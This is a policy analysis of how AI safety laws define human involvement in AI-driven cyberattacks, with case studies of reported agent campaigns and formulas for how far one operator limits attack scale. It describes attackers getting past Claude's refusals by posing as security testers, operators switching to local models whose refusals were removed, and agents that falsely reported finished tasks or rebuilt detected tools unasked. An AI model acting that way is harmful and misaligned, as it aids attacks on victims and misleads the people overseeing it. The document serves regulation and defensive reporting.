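The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE bill, used the same wording. It covered crimes that a model committed with "no meaningful human intervention" if they seriously injured or killed at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of damage. If an "intervening human actor" caused the harm, the developer's activities could still count as a cause if they were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm.

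This was a more sensible way to deal with a criminal, because it used the criminal's involvement to decide how far the developer was responsible rather than as a reason to disregard the attack. But it was of limited help to B because the same definition still contained the no-human condition.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the intervening-actor rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise replaced much of that text. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the new definition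 of catastrophic risk. Its conduct clause and "single incident" limit are the same as California's, so B is as uncertain in New York as in California.

Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it occurred. The developer cannot wait for certain proof of what the operator did.

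New York has also created an office to implement its law, with power to make rules, so the office could explain what makes oversight meaningful. California has no comparable way to clarify its law. Its Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, but according to the committee's September analysis, these concern which models and developers the law covers, not the meaning of catastrophic risk.

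### The EU's Code of Practice and the federal bills

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers that sign the code must identify a model's risks before major decisions such as a release. Cyber offence is one of four risks that need particular attention, along with weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

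The code defines cyber offence as risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Examples include making attacks much easier for malicious people and increasing the impact of attacks by automatically finding flaws or scaling up operations. The definition sets no condition on human involvement, though "enabling" implies that someone is being helped. B fits the definition unless its methods were too ordinary to count as sophisticated.

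Because loss of control is a separate category, an attack matters with or without an operator, and the operator's presence affects only how a developer classifies it. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the cyber category follows the EU's approach, while the loss-of-control category contains California's list of autonomous crimes.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), one of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. "Unintended" could exclude B for a new reason, because its operator intended every attack. If the word refers to the developer's intentions, however, B would be covered. The other two, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act,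 focus on oversight and approval of models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

The table compares the state and EU texts on the assumption that B caused enough harm to meet each rule's threshold, and that all of the harm counts as one incident where a rule requires a single incident.

| Text | Human condition for cyberattacks | Does it cover campaign B? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | None for critical infrastructure; "limited" oversight for other crimes | Yes |
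| SB 53, July 2025 version | None | Yes |
| SB 53, as enacted | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Open |
| RAISE Act, original version | No meaningful intervention | Open |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53, as enacted | Open |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Yes, if the attacks were sophisticated |

### How older rules treat nominal human involvement

Lawmakers have previously imposed duties that apply only when no human is involved, and people soon found that they could avoid these duties by adding a human. Two of these rules, one on automated decisions and one on hiring software, suggest how a test of "meaningful" human involvement might work.

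#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The obvious way to avoid this restriction is to have an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends.

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Working Party also told companies to record how much human involvement there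 is and at what stage.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders a score predicting whether a person would repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

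The UK has since put the idea into law. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and the government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase but includes no guidelines and no power to issue them.

#### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define as cases where the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score against other evidence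 can conclude that the law does not apply, and does not have to tell anyone.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have relied on the human-discretion test. An outsider could not tell these employers from those ignoring the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

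The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. A candidate who never receives a notice has little reason to complain. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

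### What carries over to criminal operators

The tests in the GDPR guidelines can be applied to B's operator, who certainly has the authority to stop the agents but may lack the competence to judge an exploit, or may see only the agents' own summary before approving it. Under SCHUFA, the operator's actual influence also matters. The operator makes 500 decisions in the campaign, five for each of 100 targets. An operator who rejects 100 plans and redirects the agents has real influence, while one who approves all 500 within seconds is only nominally involved. A perfect approval rate is not conclusive, however, because the agents may have proposed nothing worth rejecting.

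These tests give a perverse result when the human is a criminal, because a criminal's oversight protects nobody. If SB 53 follows them, a criminal's campaign counts towards catastrophic risk when the criminal is careless but not when the criminal is diligent, even though a diligent criminal may do more harm.

SCHUFA's reasoning about gaps is also weaker support in California. The Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly to keep the right it was meant to protect effective. A California court is not bound by that judgment and would see that the Legislature deliberately narrowed its definition.

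Meaningful human oversight is even harder to verify when the operator is a criminal. An employer knows how its recruiters use a score, and a company under the GDPR has to be able to show how it complies. A criminal has no duty to keep records and has good reason to hide their actions. The developer sees approvals that the operator types into its service, but not decisions made elsewhere, such as a list of victims drawn up in advance. The developer is still usually the first to judge whether the oversight was meaningful, and it avoids having to report the incident if it decides that the oversight was. The public can report incidents too, but California's Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports.

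Employers can avoid their own duties by keeping a recruiter involved, but SB 53 gives the operator of a criminal campaign no duties to avoid, so the operator is unlikely to add a token human checkpoint just to spare an AI company a report. The greater danger is that a developer will give too much weight to a few human approvals in its logs.

That judgment would be hard to challenge later. To penalise a developer for not reporting, the Attorney General would probably have to show that an unidentified criminal had exercised no meaningful oversight. Until a court or regulator clarifies the phrase, a developer that finds a campaign like B with losses near the legal limit would do better to report it and describe what it knows of the operator's role. A cautious report has little downside, while failing to make a required one can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

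## Recording what the human did in a campaign

Judging a real campaign requires knowing what the person did, as well as that a person took part. OpenAI's goal clause depends on what the operator supplied, California's conduct clause depends on whether the operator's oversight was meaningful, and output per operator hour depends on how long the work took. Published accounts rarely set out these facts in one place. A recording sheet collects them and shows which are missing.

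### The recording sheet

| Question | What to write down | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the targets? | Whether a person named each target, set criteria or left the choice to the agents | Choosing victims is a way of directing an attack, but it does not help the model find flaws or write exploits |
| Who planned the attack? | What the person supplied: a goal, some preferred methods or a full plan | OpenAI's goal clause allows only a high-level goal |
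| Who approved risky steps? | The number of approvals, what the person saw first, and how many plans they refused or changed | Refusals and changes show real influence |
| Who corrected errors? | Each correction, and whether the agents were stuck without it | A correction may supply an ability the model lacks |
| Who reviewed the results? | Whether a person checked them, and whether this changed what the agents did next | A review between targets can steer a campaign, but a review at the end cannot |
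| How long did each take? | Hours of human work for each answer above, with preparation on a separate line | Output per operator hour depends on it |

The top of the sheet should give the dates, the number of targets and breaches, the source of the evidence and the models used. It should list the models because capability thresholds apply to individual models, and many campaigns use several.

If a source does not mention something, the assessor should enter "not stated", never "nobody", because an account that leaves out approvals does not show that the agents acted without them. The assessor should also mark any answer they inferred.

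### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. The group's own software ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divided each attack into small tasks for groups of agents.

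The operators gave Claude the targets and posed as employees of security firms to convince it that it was doing defensive testing. After that, they mainly made decisions at checkpoints. They approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take and keep.

Anthropic reports how long the agents and the operator worked in two examples. In one, the agents spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. In the other, the agents spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

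The times may not include all of the human work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so someone had to validate the results. Anthropic does not say who did this or how long it took. If the operators checked credentials outside Claude, Anthropic could not have seen it.

#### What the percentages measure

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the "total effort". The two figures are shares of different things, although they add up to 100%. Tactical work excludes the strategic decisions that people made, which total effort presumably includes. Anthropic based the first figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but does not explain how it converted these into a percentage.

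The human share of the work depends on the unit. In the two timed examples, the operator accounts for about 3 to 5% of the working time, assuming the shortest operator time goes with the shortest total time and the longest with the longest. The share would be far smaller if counted by requests, because the agents made thousands of them, and 100% if counted by approvals at the checkpoints. A threshold that refers to "90% of the work" would therefore be useless without a unit. The same applies to looser phrases, such as Anthropic's later statement that agents did "nearly all of the work" in a data theft affecting about 200 organisations.

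In a shorter announcement of the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. This is more useful than a percentage because it is a count of something definite, but "campaign" is ambiguous. If it means the whole operation, the operators made at most six critical decisions. But the full report often uses the word for an attack on a single target, in which case they could have made up to 180 across 30 targets, though probably fewer, since most of the attacks failed before the later checkpoints.

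#### Objections to Anthropic's account

Several critics disputed how autonomous the campaign was. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* judged it not quite autonomous, despite its extensive use of agents. In SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace said the AI coordinated standard tools and let an operator give commands in plain language instead of writing scripts.

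Lewis's description suggests an operator who directs individual steps, whereas Anthropic reports that reconnaissance went ahead without human guidance. To support this, Anthropic cites request rates of several operations per second, too fast for anyone to have typed each request. These rates are good evidence of automation, but they do not show how much of the plan came from the model. The group's own software tracked the attack and managed the transitions between phases, so people had written part of the plan into it beforehand.

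*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* raises a different objection, that the campaign had a low success rate, perhaps because Claude falsely reported to the attackers that it had completed tasks. This objection concerns how well the agents worked rather than how much of the work they did. It still matters for a capability threshold, because agents that need a person to catch their false reports may not be able to complete an attack alone.

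Anthropic does not appear to have answered these critics directly. It had already conceded part of their case in its original report, where it called Claude's false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks and acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used. Both sides also accept that people chose the targets and approved the critical steps, so they disagree mostly about emphasis.

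### A campaign with several levels of human involvement

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage actor that the company calls GTG-20006. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, among them ministries, embassies and defence companies. Its AI agents did much of the work, from setting up infrastructure to sorting stolen data. When a security product detected one of the actor's tools, agents rebuilt the tool without being asked.

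According to Anthropic, the people involved stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instruction files. This statement comes from a passage on phishing, so it may not describe the whole campaign. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that a human made each targeting decision, and that some scheduled jobs, such as collecting files from victims' cloud storage, ran with no human involvement.

These statements can all be true because they concern different tasks. But if an assessor entered one answer for the whole campaign, the verdict could depend on which statement they chose. The sheet should therefore have a separate entry for each major task, at least where the human role varied.

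Revising instructions is also easy to misclassify. It is a correction if the operator rewrote a file because the agents kept failing, but planning if the operator wanted them to pursue something new. Either edit can affect every later attack, so it may have far more influence than approving a single step.

Anthropic adds that several of the most serious breaches in its report came from operations that a human directed at every step. A campaign can therefore be serious even if its record lists many human decisions.

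### Over a hundred breaches from a short instruction

In October 2026, Reuters reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere (carried by Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks*, 2026). The hacker used Cairn, an open-source platform on which AI agents work towards a set goal, along with DeepSeek and Claude Code.

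The hacker described their preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. From September 25 to mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took them about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, estimated that the hacker had used about $5,000 worth of AI, or about $50 per breach. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken.

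Snorre Fagerland, who had found the hacker's control panels open on the internet, told Reuters that the case showed agents completing complex break-ins without human intervention. His *Inside Cairn* (2026) gives more detail on the human role. It links 14 panels and over 1,100 attack projects to the same Chinese-speaking actor, who appeared to use extensive automation to feed tasks to the agents. A typical task described the sites as real shops in four countries, within a certain range of traffic, and said that software had checked that they accepted orders.

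Someone must have decided to attack shops of that size in those countries, even if no one picked the individual shops. The platform also lets a human give the agents hints. Whether this operator did so is not stated, and it matters because a hint could let stuck agents continue.

The campaign may also have had more than one operator. Reuters refers to a hacker, while Fagerland sometimes calls the same cluster a group. If several people shared the work, the breaches would be the same, but output per operator hour would be much lower.

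### An operator who did not want to be bothered

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who built a network of 12 AI agents and targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, including the theft of medical and personal data.

The operator had told the agents not to bother them, so the agents made decisions the operator might have overruled, such as passing over a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. The agents also made many mistakes and sometimes produced more information than one person could handle. Acronis does not say how many hours the operator spent sorting through it.

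Human involvement in this campaign was low partly by choice, and that choice made the campaign worse. The missing checkpoints don't show that the agents could do the job well alone. An assessor should compare the number of attempts with the number of confirmed breaches, but Acronis gives no total for confirmed breaches.

Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, so the operator switched to less effective local models whose refusals had been removed. The campaign is therefore evidence of what those local models can do, but it provides little evidence about whether the commercial models have crossed a threshold.

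### Google's report of attacks with no human in the loop

On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a case that seems to come closest to the invented campaign A. Russian-speaking attackers had built a system that Google named exploit_agent. It compared popular web software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it automatically. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) points out that two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets.

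Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human in the loop at any stage. But the sentence he quotes from Google refers only to automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which need not include stealing data or making money from it. Investigators found victims' data and other attack scripts on the same server, but neither Otto nor Riley reports whether the agents or a person ran those scripts.

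There are also traces of human involvement at the start of the campaign. A configuration file had a comment showing where the user should enter access keys, and the victims' data suggested a focus on French media, entertainment and education sites. If someone chose that focus, a person decided whom to attack, even though nobody approved the individual attacks.

Even if no person took part, the case does not meet OpenAI's exploit clause, because exploit_agent worked from flaws that vendors had already fixed.

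### A fake-news operation run by one person

The same questions apply outside hacking. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news for livestreams. The person wrote a program that requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. It generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. A second program scheduled the resulting videos well in advance.

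Anthropic judges that the operation ran "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight" once the person had set it up. The person had chosen the audience, the political message and the format, so nearly all the known human work came before the first batch. Anthropic does not say whether the person read the stories before publication. That omission matters more here than in a hacking case, because reading and selecting stories is much of an editor's work.

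### The completed sheets

In this table, "not stated" means that the accounts cited above for that case do not give the answer. The last column covers human time, not the agents' working time.

| Campaign | Targets | Plan | Approval of risky steps | Correction of errors | Review of results | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002, espionage | People | People built the software; agents worked out the details | People, at critical points | Someone had to validate findings; who did so is not stated | People, before taking data | 2–10 and 5–20 minutes in two examples; total not stated |
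| GTG-20006, espionage | People, case by case | People wrote and revised the instructions | Not stated; none for some scheduled jobs | Agents rebuilt tools; people revised instructions | People reviewed stolen data | Not stated |
| Cairn, shop websites | Automated feed; who set its criteria is not stated | A person outlined tactics; agents did the rest | No person, according to Fagerland | Not stated, though a person could add hints | Not stated | Not stated |
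| BOSSAI | The operator, though agents ruled some out | The operator built the network; the rest is not stated | Agents had orders not to ask | Not stated | The operator, at least in part (inferred) | Not stated |
| exploit_agent | Not stated; possibly a person | The system | No person, according to Google | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bangladesh, fake news | A person chose the audience | A person wrote the program and set the themes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

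The accounts are most informative about targets and planning, and least informative about time. Only the GTG-1002 report says how long the humans spent on any task, and it does so for just two examples. Developers could help fill this gap without revealing a method of attack by publishing how many messages the operators typed, over what period, and how many of those messages changed the agents' plans.

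### Skill and orchestration

The planning column is especially important because an operator's software may be a better indicator of danger than the operator's expertise. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

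Technical skill and the number of attack techniques an actor used were both weak guides to risk. Their correlations with the rest of the score were 0.28 and 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The tasks actors gave the model were more informative. The 54 actors who used it to move between machines inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

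GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, though dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many techniques as its 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set it apart, meaning that the group's software linked the stages of an attack so that the AI could carry them out and make decisions along the way instead of just giving advice. They argue that orchestration, more than skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

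Their evidence against skill is stronger than their evidence for orchestration. They assessed skill across all 832 accounts, but the standard catalogue of techniques they used has no entry for orchestration, so the argument for it rests largely on GTG-1002. The score also counts the model's contribution to the harm, so it tends to be higher for actors who hand over more of the work. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail.

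The study still gives good reason not to treat unskilled operators as a minor threat. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled actors using AI in live operations.

### Different meanings of "autonomous"

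Reports often call a campaign autonomous when only part of it was. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the word for a campaign in which an AI agent searched for targets and started attacks without human intervention. But the confirmed impact came from the operator's manual exploitation. An assessor who read only the label would wrongly attribute the breaches to the agent.

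In July 2026, attackers compromised 85 Taiwanese government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The security firm Dream described their tool as autonomous. According to Codekeeper, Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep objected that someone had still picked the target and set the objective, and Taiwan's digital ministry described a combination of manual operations and AI agents. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* nonetheless states that the ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack.

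Thomas's standard is so strict that even campaign A would not count as autonomous. Dream's label is too loose, because it leaves out the manual work. The sheet should avoid the word "autonomous" and record who did each task, as in "agents found the flaw and got in without approval; a person chose the ministry".

Labels can also become stronger with repetition. In 2025, Anthropic treated full autonomy as something GTG-1002 had not achieved. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the same campaign as carrying out "autonomous attacks", without qualification.

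### Who saw the operator?

Nearly all the evidence about these campaigns comes from AI developers and security firms. The evidence for the Cairn and exploit_agent cases came from servers that the attackers had left exposed, which seems to contradict Forrester's argument that only AI vendors have enough visibility into how attackers use their models.

Cases found through exposed servers are also a biased sample, because they include only careless operators. Fagerland found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and supposed that state-sponsored actors know how to secure theirs. If people who neglect security also neglect supervision, these cases could easily overstate how often operators leave their agents unattended.

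Human work done outside the AI service is especially easy to miss. Anthropic describes an influence operation aimed at Iranians in which stored instructions let a shared agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. A committee still approved the content, and correctors passed it to managers for review. Anthropic found signs of this process, but someone who saw only the agent's sessions might have recorded that nobody reviewed the work.

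Developers and security firms also have products to sell, and a striking attack can help them sell protection against it. This makes independent checks of their figures valuable, though it doesn't justify dismissing the figures. In the Cairn case, Reuters itself identified the victims from the hacker's activity, and several companies acknowledged incidents. This supports the claim that the breaches happened, but it is weaker evidence that no person intervened, since a victim cannot see whether a person is involved in the attack.

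### Counting the setup work

The most common omission is the work done before a campaign starts. ITPro describes a case from Google's research in which an attacker planned, built and ran a campaign in under six hours and compromised thousands of credentials. The AI managed much of the campaign without manual intervention, but it followed instruction files prepared in advance. The six hours do not appear to include the time spent writing those files.

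The figure of fewer than 100 characters in the Cairn case has the same problem. A person can type that much in a couple of minutes, but someone also had to set up 14 panels and an automated supply of targets. The $5,000 covers only AI model use, not servers or human labour.

A campaign record should list setup time separately from time spent at checkpoints. An operator who spends 50 hours building a system can use it on ten targets or a thousand, but each additional target adds approval time. A combined total would make a small first campaign look labour-intensive and hide how little of the operator's time the next one would take.

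Strangers may have done some of the setup. Cairn, for example, is free to download, and its author told followers it was not designed for hacking. The years other people spent on such tools should not count as the operator's hours, but the sheet should name the tools, because anyone else can start with them too.

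## Working out how far one remaining human limits a campaign

Agents are easy to copy, but an operator has only so many hours in a day. If the agents in a campaign wait for a person's decisions, that person's attention limits how many targets they can reach. A few figures from the recording sheet are enough to estimate the limit.

### The daily limit

An operator who works H hours a day has 60H minutes to spend. If each target needs d decisions and each decision takes t minutes, then:

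targets per day = 60H / (d × t)

The operator of campaign B makes five decisions per target at six minutes each, so an eight-hour day allows 480 / 30 = 16 targets. At that rate, all 100 targets take six and a quarter days.

Even an operator who never slept could only triple the limit. Faster decisions can raise it much more, to 96 targets a day at one minute each and 576 at ten seconds. If an incident report states only that a person approved all five steps, it gives the number of decisions per target (d) but not the time each one took (t), so a reader can't tell whether the campaign was limited to 16 targets a day or 576.

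The limit matters only if the operator has more targets than they have time to handle. An espionage group with 30 chosen targets could put them all through B's checkpoints in two days, and removing the operator would hardly make the campaign larger. For someone who wants to extort money from every poorly defended company in a country, the operator's time may be the main obstacle.

### Fan-out: how many agents one person can run

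Robotics researchers met the same problem when they tried to let one person control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculated it as:

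fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the person can attend to three other robots while the first one works, for a total of four. This calculation assumes the robots are identical and don't depend on one another.

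If each attack in campaign B runs for 120 minutes before it reaches a checkpoint, the fan-out is 120 / 6 + 1 = 21, so one operator can keep 21 attacks going. Fan-out is the number of attacks that need their own decisions, not the number of agents. A lead agent with ten subagents counts once because the operator answers only once for all of them.

A high fan-out does not by itself mean a high output. Each of B's targets takes 5 × 126 minutes, or 10.5 hours, so 21 simultaneous attacks finish two targets an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day, which is the same as the daily limit. If the agents worked twice as fast, the fan-out would fall to 11 and the output would still be 16 a day. An operator who is already fully occupied benefits from a model that needs fewer or shorter decisions, but not from a faster one. The number of agents someone ran at once, even if it was 50, is therefore weak evidence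 of how many victims they could reach.

Better machines can raise fan-out without any change in the person. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people compete for cash prizes by searching simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 of them active. The most capable robots planned routes around nearby obstacles, and people kept 5.1 active, or 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. The effort of dealing with each robot stayed about the same. By analogy, a fan-out measured against poorly defended companies will probably be too high for hardened ones, where agents get stuck more often.

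Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run alone, but this greatly overestimated how long people left them alone in practice. Users stepped in early because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an early 2026 study of millions of interactions, similarly concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". An operator's habits are therefore poor evidence of what a model can do alone.

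Interaction time is also easy to underestimate. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to look at in the morning. The fan-out is 71 if the user needs six minutes to deal with them, but 8 if a proper review takes an hour.

### What a human share of 10 to 20% means

Reports more often give human involvement as a percentage than in minutes. If AI takes over all but a share s of the hours people would otherwise have worked, output per operator hour rises by a factor of 1/s. A human share of 20% means five times the output per hour, and a share of 10% means ten times. The table applies this to 100 targets, starting from campaign C's 40 hours per target.

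| Human share of C's labour | Output per operator hour, compared with C | Human hours for 100 targets | Targets per eight-hour day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (campaign C) | 1 | 4,000 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 5 | 800 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 400 | 2 |
| 5% | 20 | 200 | 4 |
| 1.25% (campaign B) | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 | 200 |

Even when AI does 90% of the work, one person can still handle only two targets a day. Removing the last few per cent of human work increases that person's output the most. Cutting the human share from 100% to 10% saves 3,600 hours and multiplies output by 10, while cutting it from 1.25% to 0.1% saves only 46 hours but multiplies output by a further 12.5.

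This complicates the earlier comparison of the three campaigns. Going from B to A saves only 49 hours, which makes the remaining operator look unimportant, but it also raises output per operator hour from 2 targets to 100. For a list of 100 targets, the 49 hours are the relevant difference, and B is nearly as dangerous as A. For a list of 100,000, B's operator would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, while A's would still need only one. That is a good reason to treat A as worse, but A's operator would soon meet other limits, such as the cost of running the agents. At about $50 per breach, the estimate for the Cairn campaign, 100,000 breaches would cost about $5 million.

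The factor of 1/s is valid only if s is a share of human labour. B's operator spends 30 minutes on each target, which is about 5% of the 10.5 hours that the target takes. Dividing 1 by that share of elapsed time gives the fan-out of 21. The same 30 minutes are 1.25% of C's 40 hours of human labour, which gives the factor of 80. The two timed examples from GTG-1002 give shares of elapsed time, so they imply a fan-out of roughly 19 to 31. They don't show how much labour the group saved, because nobody knows how long people would have taken to do the same work.

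Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. These shares of decisions can't be converted into hours of human work. The study also found that an instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. If that holds for attackers, an unskilled operator will have to step in more often than a skilled one and will reach the attention limit sooner.

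Supervision also adds new work. If the operator keeps 1% of the original labour but spends another 4% watching the agents, output rises by a factor of 20 instead of 100. The same 4% would reduce output much less if the operator still did half the work.

### Waiting, checking and batch approval

The basic limit leaves out delays, false results and decisions that cover many targets at once. Each can matter more than the approvals themselves.

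#### Waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that fan-out ignores the time machines spend waiting for a person. Machines may queue when several need help at once, or the person may not notice that one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. In their simulation, people supervised four drones, and including the waits lowered the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%, mostly because people failed to notice problems. The predicted number fell by 36% even with a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions.

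If B's agents wait an average of an hour at each checkpoint, this formula cuts the operator's fan-out from 21 to just under 3. That would be reasonable for drones, which can miss a deadline while they wait, but an agent paused at a checkpoint often loses nothing. With the one-hour wait, an operator running 21 attacks at once finishes about 11 targets a day instead of 16, and can get back to 16 by running 31.

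Waiting for approval becomes the main limit if the operator cannot run more attacks, or if access may disappear in the meantime. CyberScoop reports that attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If they had stopped overnight for approval, the owner might have cancelled the token before they resumed.

A busy operator also makes worse decisions. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were occupied more than 70% of the time. If B's operator stays below that level, the limit is 11 targets a day.

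#### Checking and batches

Agents that report false successes give the operator more to do. If each target produces k results to check and each check takes v minutes, the operator spends an extra k × v minutes per target. Approving targets in batches has the opposite effect, because a decision that covers b targets costs each of them only t / b minutes. Together:

operator minutes per target = (d × t / b) + (k × v)

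| Change to campaign B | Operator minutes per target | Targets per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 16 |
| Three more minutes per decision to recall the case | 45 | 11 |
| Two 15-minute checks per target | 60 | 8 |
| Ten 15-minute checks per target | 180 | 3 |
| Batches of ten; each decision takes five minutes plus one minute to read each case | 7.5 | 64 |
| Batches of ten; each decision takes six minutes because the operator doesn't read each case | 3 | 160 |
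| The same unread batches, plus two 15-minute checks per target | 33 | 15 |

Two checks per target take as long as all five approvals, so the operator of an unreliable model can easily spend more time checking than approving. Once checking takes up most of the time, batch approval hardly helps, as the last row shows. An operator can avoid this work by ignoring false results and accepting more failures, or by having software do the checks. If one target in ten ends in a breach, 16 targets a day means fewer than two breaches. However, attacks that fail early need fewer decisions, which leaves time for more targets.

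If the results need no checking, batching decisions can remove the limit almost entirely. Suppose each of B's five decisions covers all 100 targets and still takes six minutes. The whole campaign then needs half an hour of human work, less than the hour A's operator spent on a single instruction. Under a rule that requires the absence of people, B would still count as less autonomous than A.

### Is the operator a real check?

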